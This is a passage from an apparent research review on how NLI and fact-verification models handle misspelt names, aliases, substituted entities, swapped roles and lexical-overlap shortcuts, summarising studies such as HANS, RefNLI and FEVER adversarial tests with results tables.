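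The researchers picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples cannot show how common each kind of error is. The paper does not break down errors by verdict, but its F1 scores provide limited evidence. On unedited claims, few-shot Mistral's F1 is almost as high as its accuracy. With digits at the 50% setting, its accuracy is 42.98% and its F1 is only 36.23%. When the test set has equal numbers of each verdict, a gap like that suggests the model gives some verdicts much too often.

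*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) suggests two possible mechanisms. Aluguvelly tested ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, and the much larger RoBERTa-large on SNLI and on MultiNLI, which has more varied kinds of text. One edit replaced ordinary words with emoji in both the premise and the hypothesis. Another added a slang expression such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis, which should not affect the answer.

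On SNLI, ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 89.07% to 80.93% with emoji and to 80.19% with slang expressions. ELECTRA's tokeniser has no entries for emoji, so it replaces each one with the same "unknown" placeholder. At least one placeholder appeared in 93.6% of the emoji examples, and the model never received the original word. The slang expressions caused no such loss, but they were absent from the model's NLI training data, and it seemed to treat them as meaningful.

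Emoji and slang also caused different kinds of errors. With emoji, ELECTRA labelled 12% of the contradictions as neutral. With slang, it labelled 14% of the entailments and 17% of the neutral pairs as contradictions, compared with 4% and 9% with emoji. So ELECTRA tended to answer neutral when a word was missing and contradiction when a word was unfamiliar, although Aluguvelly also describes cases where unfamiliar words led to neutral.

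For a verifier, this would mean that an unreadable name tends to produce "not enough information", while a readable but strange name may produce "refuted". The FEVER examples are compatible with that, since look-alike characters from other alphabets mostly led to "not enough information" and ordinary letter swaps gave a mixture. However, the slang expressions were extra words with no counterpart in the premise, whereas "Novka" has a near match in the evidence, so a model may handle it differently.

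A tokeniser that can represent every character does not remove the problem. RoBERTa has such a tokeniser and never needs a placeholder, but it also lost 8.0 points from emoji on SNLI. The tokeniser split each emoji into several pieces, which raised the average number of pieces per word from 1.15 to 1.35. A foreign character in the middle of a surname could split the name in the same way.

The size of the effect also depends on the text. On MultiNLI, emoji lowered each model's score by less than one point. SNLI's captions are short, so losing one noun can change the answer. FEVER claims are also short, and names are often their most important words.

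### Aliases and other names for the same person

An alias, unlike a misspelling, may look nothing like the name it replaces. Comparing letters cannot match "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" to "Pelé", so the verifier has to get the connection from the evidence or from what it learned earlier.

Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, built six kinds of difficult claim for a competition in which some teams tried to defeat other teams' complete fact-checking systems. One kind replaced names with uncommon aliases. Across all six, the systems found the right evidence and gave the right verdict for only 20% of the data. That figure does not isolate the effect of aliases, and both wrong verdicts and failures to find the evidence lower it.

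The most detailed results on name variants come from a test of memory. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models factual questions without giving them any evidence. Each question appeared once with the title of the entity's Wikipedia article and once with another name that Wikipedia redirects to that article. The correct answer was the same both times.

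The dataset has 15,888 such pairs, sorted by how the names differ. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, changed the outcome least often. For example, Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, gave the same birthplace for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Common errors, including misspellings, changed the outcome more often, and aliases and abbreviations changed it most often. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Pythia-12B identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

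In a preliminary experiment, Pythia-12B answered 7,106 questions correctly with the usual name, but got 2,821 of them, or about 40%, wrong with another name. In 608 cases, it failed with the usual name but answered correctly with the other one. So an alias mostly makes a fact harder to recall, but sometimes makes it easier.

These results measure recall, but a verifier is given the fact and does not need to remember where Coetzee was born. It does need to recognise that the two names belong to the same person. Nishida and colleagues tested this separately by asking Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same entity. It accepted only 33% of the true matches overall and 21% of those that involved common errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on matches and non-matches, was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

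A verifier with the same weakness would often answer "not enough information" when a claim uses an alias. But Pythia-12B is an old model without instruction training, and a verifier's evidence may contain clues that the bare question did not. None of the newer models among the 13 was fully consistent on the factual questions, though the matching test covered only Pythia-12B.

There is even less direct evidence on transliteration. The spelling variants in this dataset include names with and without accents, which is a different kind of variation from "Chaikovsky" and "Tchaikovsky", and all the questions were in English. Since small spelling differences did little harm to recall, a transliteration that changes one letter may be fairly safe, while one that changes most of the name may behave more like an alias, but no result here tests this on a fact verifier.

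### Failures to find the evidence

In a complete system, an unusual name can also keep the search from finding the right evidence. Kim and Allan designed part of their attack to do this by making it hard to derive good search terms from the claim. According to Liu and colleagues, an attack by Hidey and colleagues that uses ambiguous names has the same effect.

Search methods differ greatly in how well they handle typos. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) studied systems that match a social media claim with an existing fact-check. They used GPT-4o to edit the claims and measured how highly each system ranked the right fact-check, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a collection of short fact-checks, the lightest typos lowered the score of BM25, a standard method based on shared words, by 15.2 points but did not lower the score of NV-Embed-v2, a method derived from a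 large language model.

Systems had more trouble with name changes when they had to search full fact-checking articles. Replacing every name in the claim lowered BM25's score by 19.2 points and NV-Embed-v2's by 13.0. Using a second model to reorder the top 50 results barely changed BM25's loss, which was still 19.1 points. Some replacements used a nickname for the same person, while others changed the entity, as when "a Harvard study" became "an Oxford study". The researchers accepted both kinds because the same fact-check would still be useful, but a verifier may have to treat them differently.

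FEVER scores verdicts with and without requiring correct evidence, and comparing the two scores can partly separate search failures from verdict failures. But search failures can also lower the verdict-only score, because a verifier given the wrong page may correctly answer "not enough information" about that page and be marked wrong.

A cleaner method is to change one component at a time. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) changes only the step that selects sentences and keeps the document search and the inference model constant. A tester could do the same for names by running each respelt claim once with the original evidence and once with the evidence the system retrieves. Errors in the first run come from the verdict step, and any additional errors in the second come from the search. Mamta and Cocarascu supplied the evidence themselves, so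 the losses they report come entirely from the verdict step.

### When a respelling names someone else

A respelling test works only if the edited name still refers to the same person or place, but random edits can change a claim's meaning. In one of Mamta and Cocarascu's examples, a swap changed the claimed release year of *No Way Out* from 1997 to 1979, but the expected verdict remained "supported". Llama and Gemma changed their verdicts to "refuted", which is correct for the edited claim, and the test counted both as errors.

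Nishida and colleagues reduced this risk for names by discarding any alternative name that was also the label of another entity in Wikidata. A respelling test could use the same filter, though it would miss people who are not in Wikidata.

Researchers disagree on whether a name with one changed letter is still the same name. Nishida and colleagues replaced one character at random to create false matches for their question about whether two names refer to the same entity, so they treated the result as a different name. Mamta and Cocarascu also changed characters at random, but they treated the result as the same name. Although each choice makes sense for its own test, a verifier could not satisfy both.

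Developers also have to choose how much spelling variation a system should tolerate. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds factual errors in text written by language models. One prompt tells GPT-4o to be lenient if a name differs by very few characters and is probably a typo, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren". Another tells it to check whether "David Sandburg" should be "David Sandberg" before searching Wikipedia. These instructions can keep the system from marking typos as factual errors, but Sandburg and Sandberg are both real surnames, so the system could also miss a claim that names the wrong person. Anschütz and colleagues did not measure the effect of these instructions separately.

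Context can help to decide whether a different spelling is a typo. If a claim says that "Maria Novka" taught Jana Weiss in Graz, and the evidence gives the same details about Maria Novak, "Novka" is probably a typo. The claim "Novka was a teacher" gives much less reason to assume one. Thorne and colleagues describe a related difficulty in FEVER, where a claim said that David Beckham was "with United" and the evidence mentioned Manchester United. Their annotators could resolve ambiguous names fairly easily because they knew which Wikipedia page the claim came from. A verifier that sees only the claim and a few sentences of evidence may have less information for resolving them.

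Human checks can remove many doubtful items. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) reports that the organisers of the 2019 competition planned to review the submitted claims by hand and exclude those that broke the guidelines. They then measured an attack's potency as the average error rate of all systems on the accepted claims. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019) notes that evaluations often ignore whether the altered claims are correct. For names, reviewers could judge whether an ordinary reader would think the respelled name refers to the same person, and the tester could drop any items the reviewers disagree on.

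When the evidence supports the original claim, a test should also count the two possible wrong verdicts separately. "Not enough information" may just be a cautious answer to the respelt claim, but "refuted" is usually a clear mistake, unless the relation allows only one answer.

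## Does the verifier notice when the claim names the wrong person or place?

NLI models often miss a wrong name unless their training data included such cases. For example, a model may infer "Peter signed a deal" from "John signed a deal". Mitra and colleagues use this example to introduce two datasets they built in 2019 to measure the problem and train models to avoid it. An unchanged verdict is an error in these tests, unlike in tests of joint renaming and respelling.

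### Changed names and switched roles

To build the changed-name dataset, Mitra and colleagues took simple sentences such as "Mary moved to the hallway" from bAbI, a dataset for testing text understanding, and replaced the name with a placeholder. They filled the resulting 398 templates from a list of 15 gender-neutral names. "Kendall moved to the hallway" and "Peyton moved to the hallway" form a neutral pair, while two identical sentences form an entailment pair. Another 945 templates came from longer sentences that mention a person, city or country. In one pair, Dublin defies international pressure over its nuclear programme in the premise, and Shanghai does so in the hypothesis.

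VerbNet, a dictionary of verb classes, provided 646 candidate verbs and 89 templates for the switched-role dataset, which contains pairs like the one about the lent bicycle. More pairs came from sentences in which annotators had marked who did what to whom.

The table gives accuracy in percent for three models, before and after the researchers added each dataset to the SNLI training data. ESIM and DecAtt are NLI models from 2016 that compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Unlike DecAtt, ESIM also processes the words in order.

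| Model | Changed names, before | Changed names, after | Switched roles, before | Switched roles, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT large | 8.37 | 80.55 | 20.81 | 72.15 |
| ESIM | 33.59 | 51.96 | 53.96 | 87.33 |
| DecAtt | 59.34 | 88.43 | 54.62 | 75.12 |

Before the extra training, BERT had by far the lowest scores, although it was the best of the three models on SNLI itself. After the training, ESIM could handle roles but still got almost half of the changed-name pairs wrong, while BERT and DecAtt did worse on roles than on names. All three kept an accuracy of 84% to 89% on SNLI.

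The role scores of BERT and DecAtt are probably less impressive than they look. Before the extra training, BERT almost certainly gave the right answer for identical sentences, so these can make up at most 21% of the switched-role test. That would leave at least 79% of the pairs neutral, and a model that always answered "neutral" would beat both BERT's 72% and DecAtt's 75%. DecAtt could not have learned to tell the roles apart in any case, because it ignores word order and has to give "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle" the same answer as "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle".

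Mitra and colleagues attribute the errors ESIM and DecAtt make on changed names to how these models match words. Names occur in similar contexts, so "John" and "Peter" have similar vectors, and the models match them almost as strongly as "John" with "John". A premise and claim that differ only in a name therefore resemble two identical sentences. The training data also contributes, because SNLI contains few names and hardly any pairs that differ only in a name. This second cause may matter more for BERT, which improved by 72 points once it was trained on such pairs.

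Shrivastava's (2019) thesis from the same project, *Understanding the Importance of Entities and Roles in Natural Language Inference*, reports results on larger versions of both datasets. After training on SNLI and switched roles, ESIM reached 93.72% on the role test, but BERT scored 49.78% and DecAtt 49.93%. DecAtt stayed within 0.2 points of 50% in every run, as expected of a model that ignores word order if half the pairs were identical and half were swapped. BERT does receive word order, so its failure must have another cause, possibly the training set-up. The other training data mattered for ESIM, which scored only 50.51% when MultiNLI replaced SNLI.

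By the thesis's own counts, about 59% of the pairs in its changed-name dataset change a date or a number rather than a name, so the score on that dataset only partly measures how the verifier handles names. Neither work gives separate accuracies for people and places, only examples of both. ESIM predicted with 99.76% confidence that a statement by Gary Johnson entails the same statement by Steve Waugh, and with 99.99% confidence that a sentence about Hong Kong's gains from free trade entails the same sentence about Melbourne.

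### Reversed names in FEVER claims

In a small experiment, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018, *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*) took FEVER claims that the evidence supports and swapped the two people in them. "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name", with "contradiction" as the expected label. They also reversed the roles in SNLI hypotheses by making the verb passive, so "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella".

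They tested DecAtt, ESIM and an early transformer language model that they fine-tuned for the task. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the reversed examples before and after it trained on similar ones.

| Model | SNLI reversals, before | SNLI reversals, after | FEVER name reversals, before | FEVER name reversals, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DecAtt | 1.1 | 50.4 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
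| ESIM | 1.4 | 98.3 | 2.9 | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 5.4 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 75.4 |

The near-perfect scores on SNLI reversals don't show that the models learned to compare the two texts. Many reversed sentences are absurd, and a classifier that received only the hypothesis labelled 96% of them correctly. The same kind of classifier labelled only 16% of the name reversals correctly, so name reversals are a better test of whether a model uses the evidence.

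The name-reversal test has only 69 items, so the transformer's 75.4% is 52 right answers. All 69 have the same expected label, so a model that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a claim names two people would do very well. To rule this out, a tester would have to score the original claims too. The model's score of zero before training is also hard to interpret. It may have still labelled the reversed claims as supported, or it may have answered "neutral", the label of 92% of its training examples.

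Another dataset by Kim and colleagues comes closer to entity substitution. They inserted invented birth and death dates after a person's name in the evidence and wrote a claim about a birth or death. In a third of the items, the claim was about a different person, taken from the same sentence where possible. For example, if the evidence gives dates for the actress Emilia Clarke and also mentions Daenerys Targaryen, the character she plays, a claim about Daenerys's birth would be neutral.

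Models trained only on FEVER got 29% to 31% of these claims right, slightly worse than random guessing. With extra training, ESIM reached 96.8% and the transformer 99.3%. Even if all the transformer's errors were on the claims about someone else, it would have got about 98% of those right. So both models could learn to match a date to the right person, at least in sentences that a program generated from a few patterns.

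The older models DecAtt and ESIM also had a problem specific to rare names. They take their word vectors from a fixed list and normally give every word outside it the same vector, which makes two unknown surnames identical. Kim and colleagues therefore assigned each unknown word one of 10,000 random vectors. BERT avoids this problem by splitting words into subwords, but its score of 8.37% on changed names shows that a model can receive two different names and still fail to use the difference.

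The same kind of error occurs with ordinary words. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) swapped related words between premise and hypothesis in SNLI. If siblings are on a footbridge, it follows that they are on a bridge, but after the swap, the premise that they are on a bridge does not entail that they are on a footbridge. ESIM classified 64.8% of such swapped pairs correctly, but only 31.5% of those whose correct label changed. It scored 93.3% when the swapped words were opposites such as "sunset" and "sunrise", which leaves the label unchanged. The models tended to give the label that was correct for the original pair. HANS, a later set of NLI tests, checks whether such errors come from relying on shared words.

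### When a different name refutes the claim

A verifier that notices the wrong name still has to choose between "refuted" and "not enough information". The choice depends on whether the relation can have more than one answer, as teaching can. Ritter, Soderland and colleagues (2008) call a relation a function if it has only one value for each subject, as "was born in" does. Replacing the value of a function normally produces a contradiction, but replacing the subject does not, because many people can have the same birthplace.

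| Evidence | Claim | Right verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Novak was born in Graz | Maria Novak was born in Linz | Refuted | A person has one birthplace |
| Maria Novak was born in Graz | Eva Huber was born in Graz | Not enough information | Many people are born in the same city |
| Maria Novak was born in Graz | Maria Novak was born in Austria | Supported | Graz is in Austria |
| Vienna is the capital of Austria | Graz is the capital of Austria | Refuted | Austria has one capital |

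Place names need particular care because two sentences can name different places and both be true. Ritter and colleagues collected pairs of sentences from the web that seemed to contradict each other and were surprised to find that most were consistent. For example, "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Austria" are both true because Salzburg is in Austria. A verifier therefore needs some knowledge of geography as well as of the relation.

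A sentence's grammar does not show which relations are functions, meaning relations that allow only one value. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) compare two cases where the claim repeats part of the relation in the evidence but changes one participant. If the evidence says that the Channel Tunnel runs from England to France, the claim that it connects France and Japan is false, because a tunnel connects only two places. If the evidence says that an aid programme buys food from the government, the claim that a government buys food may still be true, because there can be more than one buyer.

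Whether a different place refutes a claim also depends on the event, as with the two boats that sank in different oceans. Evidence that President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas refutes the claim that he was murdered in Washington, because he was murdered only once. But a report of soldiers killed near one Iraqi town does not refute a report of soldiers killed near another, since there were many such attacks.

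Researchers also disagree about how strictly to define "contradiction". De Marneffe and colleagues count two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. They therefore label "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. Mitra and colleagues are stricter and label the similar pair about the lent bicycle neutral. Their reading suits a fact-checker better, because a lack of support is not enough to call a claim false.

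### How a wrong expected label distorts the score

Suppose a tester replaces a name in 100 supported claims, and the evidence refutes 40 of the new claims but neither supports nor refutes the other 60. If the tester labels all 100 "refuted", a verifier that judges every claim correctly scores only 40%, while one that always answers "refuted" scores 100% despite being wrong about 60 claims. If the tester labels them all "not enough information", the correct verifier scores 60%.

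In their versions of the changed-name data, Mitra and colleagues expect "neutral" when a person or place has changed, whereas Shrivastava expects "contradiction" for the same pairs. He reasons that SNLI's annotators treated the two sentences in a pair as descriptions of one event. On that assumption, if Dublin defied the pressure, Shanghai did not. But a fact-checker can't assume that the evidence and the claim describe the same event. Evidence that Hong Kong stands to gain more than most from free trade does not refute the same claim about Melbourne. A verifier trained on Shrivastava's labels would learn to reject claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

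Some role swaps have the same problem. Shrivastava removed swapped sentences by hand when they did not contradict the original, but his list of verbs and phrases still includes "meet", "collide" and "is a friend of", which usually hold in both directions. Kim and colleagues excluded such verbs automatically, but their filter would still let through a verb like "praise", for which the reversed claim may be true or false.

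Human labels avoid most of these errors. The *Breaking NLI* dataset has 8,193 pairs in which the two sentences differ by one word or phrase, and each pair's label is the majority choice of three annotators. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also hand-labelled the pairs whose meaning might change after an exchange. An easier safeguard is to report how often the verifier still answers "supported". Once the tester has removed cases such as Graz and Austria, that verdict is wrong whether the correct label is "refuted" or "not enough information", so the share of "supported" verdicts measures how often the verifier misses the wrong name.

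### Evidence about someone else

A verifier can also receive evidence about the wrong person when nobody has edited the claim. A search may return a sentence about a namesake, or one in which "he" refers to somebody the claim does not mention. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark, RefNLI, from such cases. The usual error here is the reverse of the one in the changed-name tests, with the model reporting a conflict where there is none.

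The researchers took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, another fact verification dataset, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. They ran a RoBERTa model on every sentence and kept only those that came from a page other than the correct one and that the model predicted would entail or contradict the claim. They drew a random sample from these and labelled 1,143 claim-sentence pairs by hand.

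They used four labels. "Entailment" and "contradiction" apply when the two texts probably refer to the same thing and the evidence settles the claim. "Neutral" means the evidence could not settle the claim under any reading. "Ambiguous" means the answer depends on whom or what the evidence refers to. For example, one claim says that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001, and the evidence says that "he" made his debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the claim is false, but the sentence alone doesn't establish who "he" is. Under the guidelines, "ambiguous" also applies when the evidence gives only a surname and nothing else identifies the person.

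The sample contained 905 neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradiction and 37 entailment pairs. Three of the researchers independently labelled 102 items, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Chen and colleagues report more than 80% false contradictions and more than 50% false entailments. These are percentages of the model's "contradiction" and "entailment" answers, not of all pairs. They trained one model, a T5, on five NLI and fact verification datasets. Judging by its precision and recall, it answered "contradiction" for 387 pairs and was wrong about 326 of them (84%). It answered "entailment" for 128 and was wrong about 95 (74%). These counts add up only if the ambiguous pairs are left out. The false contradictions then make up about 32% of the remaining 1,008 pairs, and the false entailments about 9%.

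Even these lower shares are higher than they would be in practice, because RefNLI contains only pairs for which a similar model had already predicted entailment or contradiction. The summary also does not hold for every version of T5. Across versions trained on different data, false contradictions made up 78% to 94% of "contradiction" answers, and false entailments made up 37% to 87% of "entailment" answers.

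The researchers trace the errors to the assumption that Shrivastava adopted from SNLI. SNLI's pair about the race car and the lonely road is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene. Chen and colleagues checked 500 pairs from SNLI and 500 from MultiNLI and found an unclear reference in almost half of them. A model trained on such data learns to treat any mismatch as a conflict.

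To test this explanation, they removed training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction whose two texts shared very few words, since those labels were likely to depend on the assumption. The share of false contradictions fell only from 84% to 80%, so the removed pairs explain at most a small part of the problem. Training on FEVER did not solve the problem either. Without FEVER in the mixture, the share was still 84%, and a model trained on FEVER alone found only 9 of the 66 real contradictions.

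An older system by De Marneffe and colleagues had a separate check for this error. Before looking for contradictions, it removed pairs that seemed to describe different events, so that the diameter of Pluto's moon would not count against a claim about Titan. On their development data, the check raised the share of the system's "contradiction" answers that were correct from 55.1% to 61.9%, while the share of real contradictions it found fell from 32.9% to 31.7%.

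A large language model did much better on RefNLI than the T5 models. With eight worked examples in its prompt, Gemini 1.0 Ultra correctly classified 90% of the neutral pairs, compared with 54% for the T5 model trained on all five datasets. About 63% of Gemini's "contradiction" answers were still wrong, but it gave only about 106 of them. It also missed 27 of the 66 real contradictions, whereas the T5 model missed five, so part of the gain came from answering "contradiction" less readily.

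The most recent model in any of these experiments is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023. The experiments do not include MiniCheck or AlignScore, two checkers built to compare a text with its source, or the prompted models of 2025 and 2026. BERT's 8.37% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current verifier would accept Peter in place of John.

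## How much do the errors come from reliance on shared words?

Reliance on shared words can explain most of the errors on role swaps and some on wrong names, but it can't explain why a verdict changes under joint renaming. A verifier relies on shared words if it tends to output "supported" when the claim's words also occur in the evidence, regardless of what the two texts mean.

### Overlap in the Novak claims

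Lexical overlap is the share of the claim's words that also occur in the evidence:

overlap = (number of different words in the claim that also occur in the evidence) ÷ (number of different words in the claim)

In the invented example, the claim is "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss" and the evidence is "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss in Graz". The evidence contains all five words of the claim, so the overlap is 5/5. The table gives the overlap after each edit and the outputs of two imaginary verifiers that use only the overlap. The strict verifier labels the claim "supported" only if every word matches, and the lenient one does so if more than half match.

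| Claim | Overlap | Right verdict | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/5 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Joint renaming (Okafor) | 5/5 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Respelling (Novka) | 4/5 | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Entity substitution (Huber) | 4/5 | Not enough information | Not supported | Supported |
| Role swap | 5/5 | Not enough information | Supported | Supported |

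The misspelt name and the wrong name give the same overlap but need different verdicts, so no rule based on overlap alone can get both right. The same is true of the original claim and the role swap. Overlap alone also can't distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information".

Counting differences in letters instead of words helps a little. Turning "Novak" into "Novka" takes two letter substitutions, while turning it into "Huber" takes five. But this method fails for pairs like Sandburg and Sandberg, and for most aliases.

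### How the predictions compare with the findings on names

Both imaginary verifiers would keep their verdict under every joint renaming, but in *What's in a Name?* BERT changed its label at least once on about 13% of the company-name pairs. MERGE, which holds word overlap constant, also found NLI problems where the answer depended on the replacement word. Something other than word overlap must cause these changes.

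The results for role swaps fit the predictions much better. Both verifiers would accept every swapped claim, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested on reversed FEVER claims got at most 4.3% of them right before extra training.

When the names were wrong, BERT behaved like the lenient verifier. The sentences about Kendall and Peyton moving to the hallway share four of their five words, so a strict verifier would have detected the difference. BERT got only 8.37% of that test right.

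Errors caused by misspelt words are harder to explain by reliance on shared words. The lenient verifier would ignore a single typo in most claims, but typos lowered BERT's score on FEVER by 7 to 19 points, depending on the baseline. Replacing adjectives with synonyms also reduces the number of shared words, yet BERT scored between 81% and 82% after that edit and only 75% after a typo. This suggests that a typo does more harm than the loss of one shared word. The comparison is rough, because the synonym edit can only change claims that contain an adjective.

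Differences in training data may explain why BERT accepted wrong names more readily than misspelt ones. In the test of wrong names, BERT was trained on SNLI, which contains few names. In the typo test, it was trained on FEVER, where many false claims name the wrong entity. Such training could teach a verifier to reject any name that does not match exactly, including a misspelt one. Running both edits on the same verifier, before and after training on FEVER, would test this explanation.

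### HANS, a test where shared words mislead

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether NLI models rely on shared words. In every item, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The items target three heuristics, or shortcuts, that a model might learn.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Example where it fails |
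|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

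Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. To keep the results separate, the researchers made sure that items for one heuristic did not also fit a narrower one.

Each heuristic has ten sentence templates, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 items, for 30,000 in total. The participants are people such as judges, lawyers and actors, who can all plausibly take either role, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with many of the reversed SNLI sentences.

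HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the choice between them was often unclear, so HANS avoids the labelling problem that affects other tests of role swaps.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, ESIM and DecAtt, did well on MultiNLI's own test and almost always recognised entailment in HANS. On the HANS examples where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, most accuracies were below 10%, although guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

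BERT did best on the lexical overlap items in HANS, but it still failed on role swaps. It was right on 39% of items such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It was right on 0% of items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". HANS uses occupations rather than names, but these items have the same structure as the Novak role swap.

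Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from relying on shared words. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the heuristic. BERT does well on grammatical tests that require distinguishing subject from object, so it can probably represent the difference, which suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem.

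An experiment by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, supports that explanation. They further trained classifiers based on Llama 2 7B on pairs chosen so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy then dropped towards zero on the HANS overlap items where the shortcut fails. Ordinary synthetic pairs did not consistently strengthen the shortcut, although the researchers had expected them to.

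### Reliance as a gap in accuracy

A low score on misleading items could also come from a model that is bad at the task in general. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, therefore measure reliance as a difference:

gap = accuracy on items that fit the heuristic − accuracy on items that violate it

All the items have high overlap. A model that always answers "entailment" has a gap of 100 points, and one that is equally accurate on both groups has a gap of zero.

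They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data. They took the median of six runs. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies.

| Model | Passes | Items that fit (%) | Items that violate (%) | Gap (points) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
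| BERT base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96.0 |

(Bandel and colleagues print a gap of 4.2 in the last row, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2.)

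Larger models and longer training both reduced the gap. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the improvement.

A smaller gap does not always mean a better model. BERT base's gap fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, about what guessing would give. The model no longer answered "entailment" to almost everything, but it had not learned to tell the two groups apart. RoBERTa had. The gap alone does not show this difference, so anyone who reports it should also report the accuracy on each group.

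How much a model relies on shared words also depends on the task. For paraphrase detection, Bandel and colleagues used pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". After six passes, the gap was still 70.9 points for RoBERTa large and 51.7 for ELECTRA large. A model that gets nearly all the overlap items in HANS right may therefore still confuse two people in another kind of text.

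### Results on newer models

BERT base can still get almost all of the HANS overlap items wrong when the shortcut fails. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained it on MultiNLI for up to five passes, and its accuracy on these items averaged 9.5% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. RoBERTa base reached 80.5%.

Much of this difference may come from how long the models trained. Judging by the listed settings, BERT got about 1,900 updates in five passes, fewer than the 2,000 it needed to reach its full learning rate. RoBERTa got about 4,400 updates and reached its full learning rate after 700. BERT's 9.5% could therefore change with longer training.

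Even RoBERTa's 80.5% is weak evidence about role swaps, which make up one of the five templates in this group. A model could fail every role swap and still score 80%. RoBERTa large reached 92.4% after six passes, so it got at least 62% of the role swaps right. RoBERTa base also did much worse on the narrower heuristics, scoring 30.2% on subsequence and 40.7% on constituent.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested large language models on HANS items in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the lexical overlap items, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples from MultiNLI.

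| Model | Fit, no examples | Violate, no examples | Fit, three examples | Violate, three examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 3.6 |

With only instructions, GPT-4 had no overlap gap and must have got every role swap right. It still missed some of the narrower cases that violate the heuristic, getting 73.5% of the subsequence items and 80.0% of the constituent items right. With names, a subsequence item might pair the evidence "The book about Maria Novak impressed Jana Weiss" with the claim "Maria Novak impressed Jana Weiss".

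Worked examples made Llama 2 70B answer "entailment" to nearly everything. Also asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the violating items from 3.6% to 66.2%. With worked examples, larger Llama 2 models did worse on these items than smaller ones, so the benefit of size that Bandel and colleagues found in fine-tuned models does not always extend to prompting.

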